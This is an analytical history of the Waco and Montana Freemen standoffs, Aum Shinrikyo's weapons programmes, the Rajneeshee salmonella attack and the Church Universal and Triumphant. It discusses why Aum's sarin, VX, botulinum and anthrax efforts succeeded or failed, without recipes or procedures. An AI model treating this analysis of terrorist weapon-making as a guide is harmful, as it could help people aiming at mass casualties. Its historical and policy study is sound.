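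### Weapons, abuse and rumours of drugs

In May 1992 the local sheriff's department told the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), which enforces federal gun laws, that Koresh was receiving large shipments of firearms, black powder and inert grenades. Danforth's *Final Report to the Deputy Attorney General Concerning the 1993 Confrontation* (2000) describes how agents came to suspect the Davidians of making illegal weapons and explosives. Wessinger notes that owning machine guns was legal, but converting a semi-automatic rifle into one required paperwork and a fee. The arrest warrant charged Koresh with unlawful possession of a destructive device, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Report to the Deputy Attorney General on the Events at Waco, Texas* (1993).

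The Davidians owned guns because they expected to defend themselves at Armageddon, and they also traded guns to support the community. First Things' *Waco* adds that they kept an armed watch against George Roden, a rival of Koresh's who had killed a man with an axe in 1989.

Former members also accused Koresh of sexually abusing girls as young as ten and said that one had given birth to his child at fourteen. The ATF was looking for machine guns and had no authority over child abuse, but a retired agent whom Wessinger quotes wrote that the reports convinced his colleagues that Koresh was "a bad guy". Kiri Jewell, a former member, later told Congress that Koresh had taught her how to kill herself with a gun when she was ten. Wessinger thinks that some former members exaggerated. Even so, the accusations were serious enough to call for an investigation, though not necessarily by the ATF.

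A rumour about drugs made the group look still more dangerous. In December 1992 the ATF told the military that its investigation did not involve drugs, and learned that it would therefore have to pay for aerial reconnaissance. The agent in charge then began asking his sources about drugs. A former member said there had been a methamphetamine laboratory on the property when Koresh took over in 1988. A National Guard airman who was not qualified to interpret infrared images noticed a "hot spot" that he thought might be a laboratory. By February the ATF's requests for military help described "a dangerous extremist organization believed to be producing methamphetamine". Danforth found that the military support was legal, but the episode shows how an agency can exaggerate a weak report when it has a reason to want the report to be true.

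The ATF also passed up an invitation to see Koresh's guns. In July 1992, while an agent was questioning a gun dealer who did business with Koresh, the dealer telephoned Koresh, who said the agents were welcome to come. The dealer held out the phone, but the agent waved it away. Former members warned that Koresh would resist arrest and that a siege might end in mass suicide, as at Jonestown, so the ATF planned a surprise raid to reduce that risk. Wessinger suspects that some officials also wanted good publicity before a budget hearing on 10 March.

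### The raid of 28 February

Koresh knew about the raid before it began. A reporter on his way to watch it asked a mail carrier for directions, and the mail carrier turned out to be Koresh's brother-in-law, who hurried home to warn him. An undercover agent who was with Koresh that morning told his commanders that Koresh knew agents were coming, but they went ahead. Seventy-six agents arrived at about 9:45. Four of them died and about 20 others were wounded. Six Davidians died that day, including a man whom agents shot hours later as he tried to get home.

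Nobody has settled who fired first. The U.S. Department of Justice says the agents came under heavy gunfire as they tried to carry out the arrest warrant, while surviving Davidians said the agents fired first. In 1994 a jury acquitted eleven Davidians of conspiring to murder federal agents but convicted several of aiding voluntary manslaughter. Wessinger reports that the jurors thought the group had acted in self-defence but was not blameless. Part of the building's front door, which might have shown the direction of the bullets, went missing. The Austin Chronicle reports that the judge in a later civil trial excluded much of the evidence about the door.

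Whichever side fired first, the armed raid strengthened Koresh's position because it seemed to fulfill his prediction that Babylon would come.

### The siege

The FBI took over the next day, and its negotiators did well at first. By 6 March, 21 children and two elderly women had come out. A total of 35 people had left by 23 March, and the negotiators spent about 215 hours talking to those inside.

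At the same time, the FBI's commanders tightened the perimeter, cut off the electricity and played loud music and irritating noises. The negotiators objected strongly. Edward Dennis, who evaluated the operation for the U.S. Department of Justice, found that the FBI sometimes applied this pressure immediately after Koresh had let people go, which may have undermined the negotiators' credibility. The people inside must have felt they were being punished for cooperating. But Dennis also thought the FBI was right to put its agents' safety ahead of the negotiations, and he blamed Koresh for how the siege ended.

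The FBI's use of armoured vehicles shows how steps that one side considered sensible precautions looked like threats to the other. The FBI feared the group's .50 calibre rifles and borrowed nine Bradley armoured vehicles from the Army. When these appeared, Koresh said he had weapons that could blow them 40 to 50 feet into the air. The FBI then obtained two Abrams tanks and five combat engineering vehicles, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

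The releases may also have left Koresh with a more loyal following. The Department of Justice believed that he had expelled most or all of those who left, because he considered them weak or troublesome. If so, the negotiators were removing some of the people most likely to argue with him. Nobody else came out between 23 March and the day of the fire.

### Koresh and the Seven Seals

Koresh would not leave without an instruction from God, and he expected to find God's plan in the Bible. According to Nancy Ammerman's 1993 review of the case, in the Hartford Institute for Religion Research's *Report to the Justice and Treasury Departments*, the FBI consulted only one person in religious studies, Glenn Hilburn of Baylor University. Hilburn gave the negotiators a set of biblical commentaries and helped them with Koresh's ideas about the "seven seals".

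In the Book of Revelation, the seals close a scroll, and opening them leads to the end of the world. Koresh claimed that only he could explain them. When the fifth seal opens, the souls of murdered believers learn that they must wait a little longer, until others have been killed as they were. A group that had just lost six members could easily have thought it was living through this passage.

Two other scholars of religion, Phillip Arnold and James Tabor, tried to reach Koresh by accepting the text's importance and arguing about its meaning. They suggested, partly in a radio broadcast aimed at him, that the waiting period might give him time to write down his message. On 14 April Koresh promised to come out once he finished a commentary on the seals. The *Bibliography on 1993 Waco Branch Davidian Controversy* says the exchange led him to reinterpret the prophecies, but that the FBI's decision-makers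 were unmoved.

The authorities had reason to doubt Koresh. On 2 March he had promised to surrender after a broadcast of one of his sermons, but then said God had told him to wait. He did start work on the commentary, however. *The Siege of the Branch Davidians at Mount Carmel Center* describes a man going outside during the final assault to signal that a tank had cut the telephone line. The Davidians wanted it repaired so they could report on Koresh's progress.

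Nobody can know whether he would have kept his promise. He had worked on the first seal for about five days, and at that pace he would have finished all seven around 19 May, so the FBI would have had to wait roughly another month.

### The gas and the fire

On 17 April, Attorney General Janet Reno approved tear gas. The negotiations had stalled, sanitation was getting worse, and the Davidians had enough food and water for many more months. The FBI planned to insert the gas in stages over 48 hours. An expert had told Reno that the gas could not cause death or permanent injury, but a toxicologist who later worked for Danforth concluded that high concentrations might kill people who could not leave a room.

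At 5:59 a.m. on 19 April the FBI telephoned the Davidians to say that gas was coming and that this was not an assault. Three minutes later a vehicle started pumping in the gas, and the Davidians opened fire within two minutes. During the morning the FBI's vehicles broke through the walls in several places. Fires started shortly after noon and quickly spread through the building. Nine people escaped. At least 20 of the dead, including five children, had gunshot wounds, and a three-year-old boy had been stabbed.

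### What the inquiries settled

John Danforth, a former Republican senator, led the largest inquiry. Reno appointed him in September 1999, after it emerged that the FBI had not disclosed firing pyrotechnic gas rounds, which can start fires. His staff interviewed 1,001 witnesses over 14 months. They concluded that no government agent fired a gun on 19 April and that Davidians had started fires in at least three places.

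There is strong evidence that people inside set the fire. Hours before it began, hidden microphones picked up people talking about pouring fuel. One said, "we only light it first when they come in with the tank". Danforth found that the agents listening at the time could not make out these words, which became clear only when technicians enhanced the tapes. A survivor, Graeme Craddock, said he saw others pouring fuel and heard a man shout, "Light the fire." Investigators also found punctured fuel cans and traces of fuel on survivors' clothes.

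People who claimed that agents had fired into the building relied mainly on 57 flashes in infrared film taken from an FBI aircraft. Danforth and the judge in the civil case arranged a field test with guns and debris, under rules that lawyers for both sides had signed. Danforth's experts attributed all the flashes to light reflecting off debris. Pathologists found no sign that high-velocity rifle bullets had hit anyone who died that day.

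The pyrotechnic rounds did not start the fire. An agent fired three of them at a construction pit about 75 feet from the living quarters, four hours before the fire began. Officials failed to disclose the rounds for six years, and Beliefnet's *Danforth Clears FBI, Feds Over Waco* (2000) quotes Danforth as saying that this failure did more than anything else to destroy public faith in the government's actions. A civil jury cleared the government in July 2000, but its verdict was advisory and the judge excluded evidence that the FBI had broken its own negotiation guidelines.

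The sociologist Stuart Wright remains unconvinced and thinks we may never know how the fire started. He compares Waco to a Rorschach test, in which people's answers reveal their own politics. Ramsey Clark, a former attorney general who represented some of the plaintiffs, also rejected the findings, telling the *Los Angeles Times* that Danforth "failed to look at what really happened" (*Report Clears Feds in Deaths of Davidians*). Wright seems too doubtful about who lit the fire, since the recordings, the survivors' accounts and the physical evidence agree. The motive is much less certain. Koresh had taught that fire could carry his followers to heaven, but Arnold suggested that they may have wanted a protective wall of flame, like the furnace that three faithful men survive in the Book of Daniel.

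Danforth and Reno agreed that the inquiry would look for "bad acts", not "bad judgment", so it did not consider whether the raid or the gas was a mistake. The remark about the tank suggests that at least some Davidians meant to light the fire only in response to an assault. The FBI did not start the fire, but the fire might not have happened that day if the FBI had waited.

Waco also led to violence by people outside the group. On its second anniversary, Timothy McVeigh, who had never been a Davidian, bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people. At his trial, the defence presented evidence about Waco.

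### What the FBI changed in Montana

The Montana Freemen drew on Christian Identity, a white supremacist religion that regards white people as the true Israelites. They issued worthless financial drafts, taught hundreds of others to do the same, and offered a million-dollar bounty for the arrest of local officials. On 25 March 1996 agents lured two leaders, LeRoy Schweitzer and Daniel Petersen, away from the group's buildings and arrested them. The others stayed on a wheat farm near the town of Jordan.

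Reno ruled out an armed perimeter. The Los Angeles Times' *'Freemen' Surrender, Ending 81-Day Standoff* reports that about 100 agents surrounded the farm but kept well away from it. Relatives could visit, and the FBI brought in about 45 intermediaries, many of whom sympathised with the group. Most made no progress. James "Bo" Gritz, a former Green Beret, gave up after the Freemen told him an invisible barrier from God protected them. A Colorado state senator also left, saying the Freemen needed "to feel some pain".

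The FBI also took advice from scholars, including Wessinger, Arnold and Michael Barkun, a political scientist. They warned against doing anything that would confirm the group's belief that it was being persecuted, and recommended terms that would let members surrender without betraying their cause. Arnold spoke at length with the sister of Gloria Ward, who was on the farm with her husband and two daughters. The sister visited the Wards' spiritual leader in a Utah jail, and he wrote to the Wards that God wanted them to leave. The FBI had the letter delivered, and the family came out on 6 June.

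On 11 June the FBI flew another member, Edwin Clark, to see Schweitzer in jail, and Schweitzer approved a deal under which a sympathetic state legislator would look after the group's papers and members could control their own legal defence. The government gave up almost nothing by agreeing to these terms. The last sixteen people came out on 13 June, without handcuffs, and later told a series of judges that the courts had no authority over them.

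The FBI used pressure too. It brought in armoured cars and helicopters, and it cut off the electricity ten days before the surrender.

### How much the comparison proves

Wessinger credits patience and respect for the Freemen's beliefs. She was one of the advisers, so she has a stake in that conclusion. FBI negotiators later told a conflict researcher that the scholars' advice had been irrelevant. Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, said in the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Found Rightists Key to Ending Montana Standoff* that the like-minded intermediaries had helped. Cutting off the power may also have helped. Because these efforts overlapped, nobody can say which of them worked.

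The two standoffs also differed from the start. Ten people died on the first day at Waco, while the Montana standoff began with two arrests and no shots. Koresh was inside, wounded, and likely to face charges over the deaths of four agents. Schweitzer was already in jail and could tell his followers to give up. There were over 100 Davidians but only about 20 Freemen, who had no single prophet. The Freemen also knew how Waco had ended, and so did President Clinton, who was running for re-election.

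The comparison shows that the FBI could outwait an armed group with apocalyptic beliefs. It waited 81 days for that group to surrender. At Waco, the 81st day would have been 19 May, about when Koresh might have finished his commentary, but the comparison cannot show that he would then have come out.

A standoff in Texas the following year adds a little support. A separatist group called the Republic of Texas seized two neighbours, then released them in a prisoner exchange. Its leader surrendered within a week, after signing a "cease-fire" that promised him a chance to argue for Texan independence in court. Two members fled, and police killed one of them.

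### Raids without violence and violence without raids

Many raids have ended peacefully. In 1984 police in Vermont took 112 children from a religious community at Island Pond, and a judge sent them home the same day. In 2008 Texas officials removed more than 400 children from a polygamist ranch, and the parents challenged the removals in court. Even The Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord, which was heavily armed, surrendered to the FBI in Arkansas in 1985.

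Official pressure is neither necessary nor sufficient for violence. Heaven's Gate faced little pressure from the state, and Aum began killing people years before the police put it under serious pressure. Congressman Ryan's visit to Jonestown was closer to an inspection than an attack, but more than 900 people died. Pressure is probably most dangerous when a group is armed and already expecting an attack, as the Davidians were, but testing this would require counting the raids on similar groups that ended peacefully.

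### The cost of waiting

Officials who hold back can also put people in danger. Nick Murnion, the county attorney who prosecuted several Freemen, waited more than a year for the federal help he had requested, according to the JFK Library's *Nickolas Murnion* (1998). During that time the FBI warned him that the Freemen planned to kidnap, try and hang a judge. In March 1995 a deputy stopped two of them in a vehicle containing thirty sets of handcuffs and rolls of duct tape. Salon (1996) reported complaints that the police had been far too slow and that the new, softer approach might merely appease outlaws. Nobody died in Montana, but the neighbours and officials whom the Freemen threatened remained at risk during the delay.

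Waiting to intervene can be even worse for people inside a group. If the allegations against Koresh were true, delay left girls under his control. In Japan, Aum went on killing while the police hesitated.

These are good reasons to intervene early, but they do not require a raid on a building full of armed people and children. In Montana the FBI arrested two leaders away from their armed followers before it began negotiating with the rest. The ATF could have tried this with Koresh, although its planners believed he rarely left the property.

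## How Aum Shinrikyo turned skilled members into weapon makers

Aum Shinrikyo wanted weapons that no dealer would sell, unlike the Branch Davidians, who could buy most of theirs. Between 1990 and 1995, Aum's leaders tried to make these weapons with the help of doctors, physicists and chemists who had joined to become monks. Their attempts with biological weapons failed and they made almost no progress on nuclear weapons, but they killed more than 20 people with nerve gas.

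The fullest account of this effort is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, and his team interviewed and wrote to former leaders, and they revised their conclusions in a second edition in 2012. They could not record the prison interviews, which lasted an hour at most. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, would not talk to them, so their account of his failures comes from his colleagues, some of whom had reason to blame him.

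### Graduates looking for enlightenment

Danzig and colleagues profile six men who led Aum's scientific work, and none seems to have joined to make weapons. Hideo Murai studied physics at Osaka University, lost interest in his research job at Kobe Steel, and read Aum's publications on yoga and psychic powers. Fumihiro Joyu left Japan's space agency after a month. Endo had been doing genetic research related to AIDS at Kyoto University. Tomomasa Nakagawa, the doctor who later helped murder the Sakamoto family, had entered altered states of consciousness without training and hoped Aum could explain why. Five of the six were monks by the end of August 1989, months before Shoko Asahara ordered anyone to obtain a biological weapon.

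The last to become a monk was Masami Tsuchiya, a chemistry student at Tsukuba University. Explaining why he joined, he told Danzig and colleagues that feelings of déjà vu had puzzled him since childhood and that he felt himself leave his body on his first visit to an Aum centre, in April 1989. In 1991 his parents locked him in their house to keep him away from the group. He escaped, took his vows and spent the next year in religious training. The staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations repeated a report that he had joined because Aum had better research facilities than his university. His own account is easier to believe, because someone who had come for the laboratories would hardly have spent a year in religious training.

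Scientific training did not put these men off Aum's claims and may have made the claims more attractive. *A Japanese Doomsday Cult’s Secret Search for Laser Weapons*, from Laser Wars, quotes the CNAS study on the inner circle's obsession with proving spiritual experiences scientifically. Tsuchiya and Nakagawa each wanted a rational explanation for a strange experience, and Aum offered one.

According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Aum later obtained lists of hundreds of people in Japan's armed forces and tried to recruit them. Former members said that about 100 current or former soldiers had joined, but the armed forces acknowledged only 20. Aum also sought police officers and employees of defence contractors. These recruits mostly helped with burglaries and military training or supplied inside information. Nearly all the people who ran the weapons work had joined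 earlier, for religious reasons, and their devotion gave Asahara a reason to trust them with it.

### From a lost election to an order

Asahara's defeat in the parliamentary election of February 1990 humiliated him. The campaign also cost about $7 million, which endangered Aum's finances for a time, and many of the monks and nuns who had left the communes to canvass voters went back to their old lives. On 11 March Asahara blamed the defeat on an international conspiracy of Freemasons and Jews, and predicted that disaster would soon strike ordinary people.

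After the defeat, he ordered Endo, Murai, Kiyohide Hayakawa and Tomomitsu Niimi to obtain the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin, a nerve poison. That spring, members tried to spread what they had made at two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religion. Nobody fell ill, and the police did not notice.

During Aum's first attempt at mass murder, Asahara invited followers to a three-day seminar on the distant island of Ishigaki, where he said they would be safe from a coming catastrophe. The attempt failed completely, but the prophecy drew about 1,000 people to the seminar, and many of them became monks or nuns. Danzig and colleagues think the turnout encouraged the leaders and left Asahara pursuing religion and violence at the same time.

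The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reports that nearly everyone regards the election as the final turning point. Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls it the apparent trigger for Aum's decision to start the apocalypse instead of just surviving it. Bleek worked on the early stages of the CNAS study, so his paper does not independently confirm that study's findings. Both sources are probably right about the timing, but Asahara already had a war in mind, and the election defeat removed his reason for putting it off. Before the Sakamoto murders in 1989, he had asked his disciples to name the most powerful poison, and Murai had answered botulinum.

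In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three of Aum's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The leaders feared a raid and dismantled their weapons facilities, although the police knew nothing about them. Aum resumed work on biological weapons in 1992 or 1993, now focusing on anthrax, and also began making nerve agents.

### Ministries, money and land

By 1994 Asahara had reorganised Aum as a copy of the Japanese government. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations identified 24 ministries and agencies. Asahara's 11-year-old daughter headed his secretariat. Murai's Ministry of Science and Technology had over 300 members. Endo was Minister of Health and Welfare, and Niimi's Ministry of Home Affairs enforced obedience among members, by kidnapping and torture if necessary. Hayakawa, the Minister of Construction, acquired land, buildings and military hardware and supervised Aum's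 operations abroad.

Aum's ministries let a handful of men commit hundreds of people and a great deal of money to a project without explaining its purpose. Members regarded Asahara as a saviour and treated his orders as the will of God, even when the orders made no sense. Danzig and colleagues conclude that this hierarchy made it easy to start the weapons programmes, staff them and keep paying for them.

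Aum's money came largely from its followers. People who took vows handed over everything they owned, which for some included a house in Tokyo. Aum also charged up to $10,000 a month for headgear that was supposed to match the wearer's brain waves to Asahara's, and it ran computer shops and noodle restaurants. One community apparently paid Aum $9.2 million to leave. The Japanese government estimated that Aum's assets grew from under 430 million yen in 1989 to over 100 billion yen, or about $1 billion, in 1995. Aum's donors had given up any right to ask what its laboratories had produced, a question shareholders would have put to a company with that much money.

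Aum had land in 11 prefectures, where it could build out of sight. Working-class members did much of the building, and two former members told Senate staff that Aum had recruited them specifically for this work. Many of the people who worked at the weapons facilities probably did not know what the facilities were for.

### Trusted before qualified

Roughly a dozen people in Aum's inner circle did the most sensitive work themselves, including the attacks. This kept the programmes secret for years, but it also limited Aum to the skills of those few people, although it had thousands of members, many of them graduates.

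Endo is the clearest example. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's point that Endo was a virologist, while both biological weapons that Aum seriously tried to make depended on bacteria. Biologists need a great deal of tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot get from written instructions, and Endo had acquired his in a different field. Kenichi Hirose, who was in charge of producing the toxin under Endo, was a physicist.

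Endo kept his programme despite repeated failures because he ranked high in the group. He owed his rank mostly to his religious attainments and fund-raising, and less to his ability as a biologist. For example, one of his suggestions led to the sale of Asahara's blood to followers.

Rank also determined who could discuss the work. In a letter to Danzig, Nakagawa listed why Endo had confided in him. First, his religious status was high enough. He also knew some bacteriology, unlike the other senior members, and had never leaked a secret. Yet the two men were wary of each other. When Nakagawa toured the laboratory before becoming a monk, he asked Endo an innocent technical question, and Endo demanded to know why. Each came to suspect that the other had secret orders from Asahara.

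In these conditions nobody could find out why an attack had failed. Endo blamed the equipment used to spread the material, while others blamed the bacteria. Nakagawa tested one product on mice and found no sign that it was poisonous, but some of the mice died anyway, which left him unsure. There was hardly anyone else to ask. According to Global Security Newswire, the leaders often exaggerated the progress of their favourite projects to please Asahara. Asahara concluded from the failures that Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

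Danzig and colleagues expect other terrorist groups to face the same choice between secrecy and skill unless a government helps them, since governments have more people and can bring in outside experts. (AI systems may now give some groups another way to avoid this choice.) They also worry about any group that already has many biologists among its trusted members. Aum had few, and it put one with the wrong training in charge of the programme.

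### The chemist who had little say

Aum's chemical programme did much better, largely because of Tsuchiya, who had studied the right subject and made sarin in the laboratory. But he was a quiet junior member, and the leaders treated him as a technician. Danzig and colleagues list him and Endo with the same spiritual title, the second highest open to disciples, so formal rank cannot fully explain this treatment. Endo had been a monk for three years longer than Tsuchiya, brought in money and ran his own ministry.

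In April 1994 Tsuchiya complained to Murai that his superiors had rejected his way of working for a worse one. Murai rebuked him harshly, and Tsuchiya concluded that he had lost because of his low status. He told the interviewers that the two men who had prevailed, Nakagawa and one other, understood no chemistry. This is one side of a quarrel, and Nakagawa was the study's most generous informant, so the account does not settle who was to blame. Even so, an organisation trying to find the better method would have let its chemist argue his case.

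The same trouble spoiled Aum's most ambitious project, a factory called Satyan 7. About 100 members worked on building and running the factory, which was valued at about $30 million. Asahara demanded two tonnes of sarin a day, far more than he could have used in any attack he is known to have planned. The builders hurried, toxic chemicals leaked, and a serious accident occurred in July 1994. Joyu tried and failed to recruit an experienced chemical engineer from Russia. The leaders shut the factory down that December.

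In their first edition, Danzig and colleagues thought the factory had made a small amount of sarin. After further interviews, they concluded that it never reached production and that all of Aum's sarin came from laboratories. A leader testified in 1997 that Aum had obtained the factory's design from a Russian source. If so, the plans were not enough, because nobody in Aum had ever run such a plant.

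Danzig and colleagues think chemical weapons are much easier for terrorists than biological ones. Danzig said when the study came out that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". But Aum had a suitable chemist and an unsuitable biologist, and one group's record can't show how much of the difference came from the science and how much from the two men. Bleek similarly thinks Aum's biological failures had as much to do with its bungling as with the difficulty of the task, and warns that another group might bungle less.

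### Matsumoto and Tokyo

A list that Nakagawa drew up for Danzig contains twelve chemical attacks. The first two, in November and December 1993, were failed attempts to kill Daisaku Ikeda, the leader of Soka Gakkai, a much larger Buddhist movement. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, dates an attempt on Ikeda to March 1994 and says that the attackers contaminated themselves. Nakagawa's dates are probably more accurate, because he was close to the programme at the time.

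On the night of 27 June 1994, members released sarin in Matsumoto, a city in central Japan, in an attempt to kill the judges hearing a commercial dispute involving Aum. The wind shifted and the judges survived, according to Fox News, but people in a nearby apartment building died. Zanders counts seven deaths, and an eighth victim died in 2008 without recovering. Encyclopedia.com's *Aum Shinrikyo* adds that 500 people went to hospital, about 200 of whom needed to stay at least one night.

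Smaller attacks followed between September 1994 and January 1995, when members tried to kill a lawyer, a journalist, the head of the victims' association, the leader of another rival religion and others. Tadahito Hamaguchi died ten days after members attacked him with the nerve agent VX in December 1994, so Bleek is mistaken in writing that Aum never succeeded when it used agents other than sarin against individuals.

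On 20 March 1995, five members released sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. The leaders expected a police raid and had prepared the attack in a hurry. Thirteen people died, and a fourteenth died in 2020 after 25 years of severe disability. Zanders counts more than 5,500 injured, while Danzig and colleagues write that 6,000 people needed hospital treatment. Many had only mild symptoms.

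As in the earlier murders, Asahara used people he trusted, who had no special qualifications for the job beyond their willingness to do it. The five included Ikuo Hayashi, a heart specialist who was Aum's Minister of Treatment, and Hirose, the physicist who had worked under Endo.

The death toll could have been much higher. Some months earlier, the leaders had destroyed their purer sarin because they feared the police would find it, and the sarin they made in March was weaker. They also never learned to spread any of their weapons reliably. Danzig and colleagues count dissemination among Aum's most serious difficulties in both programmes.

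### Why failure did not stop them

All of Aum's biological attacks failed, and so did many of its chemical ones. One member fell into a tank of what was supposed to be botulinum toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. Leaks and spills poisoned members in the chemical programme. Aum kept its laboratories running despite these failures, when a more cautious group might have gone back to guns or knives.

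Aum dropped its programmes several times but always returned to them with a new agent or a new plan. Danzig and colleagues found this persistence impressive and a little frightening. "Terrorists need time; time will be used for trial and error," they write, in a passage that Fox News quotes. They compare the danger to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty and the player learns too late which one is loaded.

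The way Aum worked helps explain why its weapons programmes persisted. Members were no longer spending their own money, and an accident did not discredit anyone whom Asahara still favoured. The hierarchy that hid bad news from him also protected the programmes from being cancelled. Members did not seem to object to the weapons themselves, either. Danzig and colleagues found no open resistance when the leaders moved from strangling people to trying to poison whole districts. Tsuchiya said he had believed that much of Aum's activity was defensive, and Asahara was telling followers that aircraft were already spraying them with poison gas.

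Aum's failures also made it hard to judge from outside. Danzig and colleagues suggest that an observer who knew only about its search for uranium would have thought the group malicious but basically harmless, while one who knew only about its chemical programme would have seen a skilled and powerful organisation. Even a truthful informant inside one programme could therefore have given a misleading picture of the whole group.

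### Uranium, lasers and rifles

Aum's nuclear effort did not get beyond prospecting. In September 1993 Asahara and 24 followers flew to Perth and went on to Banjawarn, a remote half-million-acre sheep station in Western Australia, apparently to look for uranium. Customs officers found undeclared chemicals in their luggage, and a court fined Endo and Nakagawa 2,400 Australian dollars each. The party stayed for eight days. When members tried to return in October, Australia refused them visas, and Aum sold the station a year later.

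After the Tokyo attack, Australian police concluded that Aum had tested nerve agent on sheep at Banjawarn, where they found 29 carcasses. Danzig and colleagues doubt this. Nakagawa dismissed the story as an internet rumour, Tsuchiya had never heard of it, and a chemist who reviewed the evidence for their study found it unconvincing.

Even with uranium ore, Aum would have needed many years and several industries to build a bomb, and money could not make up for lacking them. Daly, Parachini and Rosenau compare three cases of nuclear trafficking or terrorism in *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor*. They conclude that large resources do not guarantee success, partly because buyers fall for scams and partly because Russian nuclear materials were better guarded than many people had thought. Aum had tens of thousands of followers in Russia and access to senior officials there, but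 never acquired a nuclear weapon.

Some other projects were closer to science fiction. Members visited the inventor Nikola Tesla's archive in Serbia to read about machines that could cause earthquakes, and the leaders talked about plasma guns and giant mirrors in space. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame many of Aum's engineering failures on this unchecked fantasy, the restrictions its ideology imposed, and a leader who kept changing his mind.

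Aum's attempt to make rifles supports the view that poor management caused some of its failures. Rifle technology was about as well understood as that of any weapon, over 100 members worked on the project, and Aum planned to make as many as 1,000 guns. Police found some finished guns and many parts. If Aum also struggled with rifles, the difficulty of the science can't explain all of its failures.

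### A smaller team in Oregon

The Rajneeshees, who had built a town in rural Oregon, succeeded with far less. They wanted to win control of the county government in the November 1984 election. They brought in several thousand homeless people to vote, and a few leaders planned to make local people too ill to vote. The salmonella attack on ten restaurants in The Dalles, the largest town in the county, was apparently a rehearsal for election day.

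Of the 751 people who fell ill, 45 went to hospital. Officials blocked the mass registration of new voters, the election plan collapsed, and the group did not repeat the attack.

Ma Anand Sheela, the guru's secretary, ran the commune and approved the plan. Ma Anand Puja, a nurse who managed the commune's medical services, was in charge of carrying it out. About a dozen people were involved. They had a laboratory, a clinic and the kind of training that many hospital workers have. The group split in 1985, and the guru publicly accused Sheela and her allies. Sheela and Puja pleaded guilty and served less than three years in prison.

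Like Asahara, Sheela gave the work to people she trusted. The person she trusted happened to have enough skill, because making people sick for a few days required little. Endo's programme had far more money but apparently never made anyone ill.

### What held each effort back

| Effort | Aim | Result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum, biological | Mass death | No known illness | Trusted skill, tacit knowledge |
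| Aum, chemical | Mass death and assassination | More than 20 dead, thousands injured | Tacit knowledge in large-scale production, time |
| Aum, nuclear | A nuclear weapon | A search for uranium | Nearly everything except intent and money |
| Rajneeshees, biological | Keeping voters at home | 751 ill, none dead | Intent |

In these programmes, Aum was short of people who had both the right practical experience and Asahara's trust, and he made the shortage worse by ignoring his best chemist. A lack of money or educated members did not stop the group in any of them, and its money allowed it to survive expensive mistakes.

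The Rajneeshees' intentions limited the harm they did. They never tried to kill hundreds of people, so nobody knows whether they had the skills to do it. A group's intentions can also change faster than its abilities. Aum went from praying for the world to attempting mass poisoning in about three years, and most of the men it needed for this already lived in its communes.

Time is the hardest of the limits to judge. Nakagawa thought that Aum would have achieved mass production within a few more years. He may have been wrong, since the factory had gone badly and a former insider might overrate the programme he served. But Aum had made its first sarin only about a year after Tsuchiya finished his religious training, and its leaders were still trying when the police arrived. Some members continued even after that. Nakagawa's list ends with attempts to release cyanide gas in an underground shopping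 area, beginning on 30 April 1995, six weeks after the subway attack.

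## Groups that armed for the apocalypse and never attacked

The Church Universal and Triumphant, in Montana, and the Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord (CSA), in Arkansas, were American groups of the 1980s. Like Aum, each followed a prophet, expected a catastrophe and stored weapons for it, but neither committed mass murder. Research that looks only at violent groups leaves out cases like these. The Montana church seems to have hurt nobody with its guns. The CSA is a much weaker example, because one of its members killed two people, others set fires, and its leaders planned far worse.

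### Shelters in Montana

Elizabeth Clare Prophet's followers believed she passed on messages from "ascended masters", enlightened beings including Jesus and the Buddha. CDAMM's *Church Universal and Triumphant and The Summit Lighthouse* puts the church's peak membership at between 5,000 and 10,000. Erin Prophet, who wrote the entry, is Elizabeth's daughter and a former church leader, so she has both inside knowledge and a personal stake.

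In late 1986 Elizabeth Prophet described a vision of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse and warned that the Soviet Union might launch a nuclear attack. The church had just lost a lawsuit to a former member, and Erin Prophet suggests that the prophecies were linked to this challenge to her mother's authority. If so, they fit Dawson's account of how leaders respond to a legitimacy crisis. The church moved its headquarters from California to a ranch beside Yellowstone National Park. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Church Universal & Triumphant / Summit Lighthouse Timeline*, Prophet told followers in her messages that they had 24 months to prepare. She later warned that March and April 1990 would be dangerous.

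Some staff members had bought several dozen assault rifles in the 1970s. In 1989 federal agents in Spokane, Washington, arrested Vernon Hamilton, a church employee who had sniper rifles he had bought under a false name. High Country News (1999) reports that his shopping list included armoured personnel carriers, and that he had written to Edward Francis, the church's vice president and Prophet's husband, about equipping an army of 200 people. The rifles were legal to own, but buying them under a false name was a crime, and both men served short prison sentences.

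Prophet told the Daily Inter Lake in 1991 that the arrest had made her "pretty angry" with Francis, her husband. The Spokesman-Review's *Reports* describes court papers in which a government lawyer cited her testimony to argue that she had known since 1973 about efforts to acquire weapons. The church replied that the lawyer had misrepresented the testimony. Prophet could have known about the guns and still been angry that Francis got caught.

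On the evening of 15 March 1990, church leaders telephoned members and gave them three hours to get underground. Thousands of people drove to about 45 shelters, the largest holding some 750. A church spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the night was a surprise practice run and that everyone was back at work in the morning (*Sect Orders Members Into Bomb Shelters*, 1990). Some members seem to have taken it more seriously. High Country News describes people looking out the next day and waving Geiger counters to check whether the bombs had fallen.

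### After the war failed to come

Prophet never admitted that her prophecy had failed. She announced that the danger would last twelve years and told followers to keep building and praying. Many of those who stayed decided that their prayers had prevented the war. The church had always taught that its "decrees", long sessions of rapid chanted prayer, could avert disaster, so they already had this explanation before the prophecy failed.

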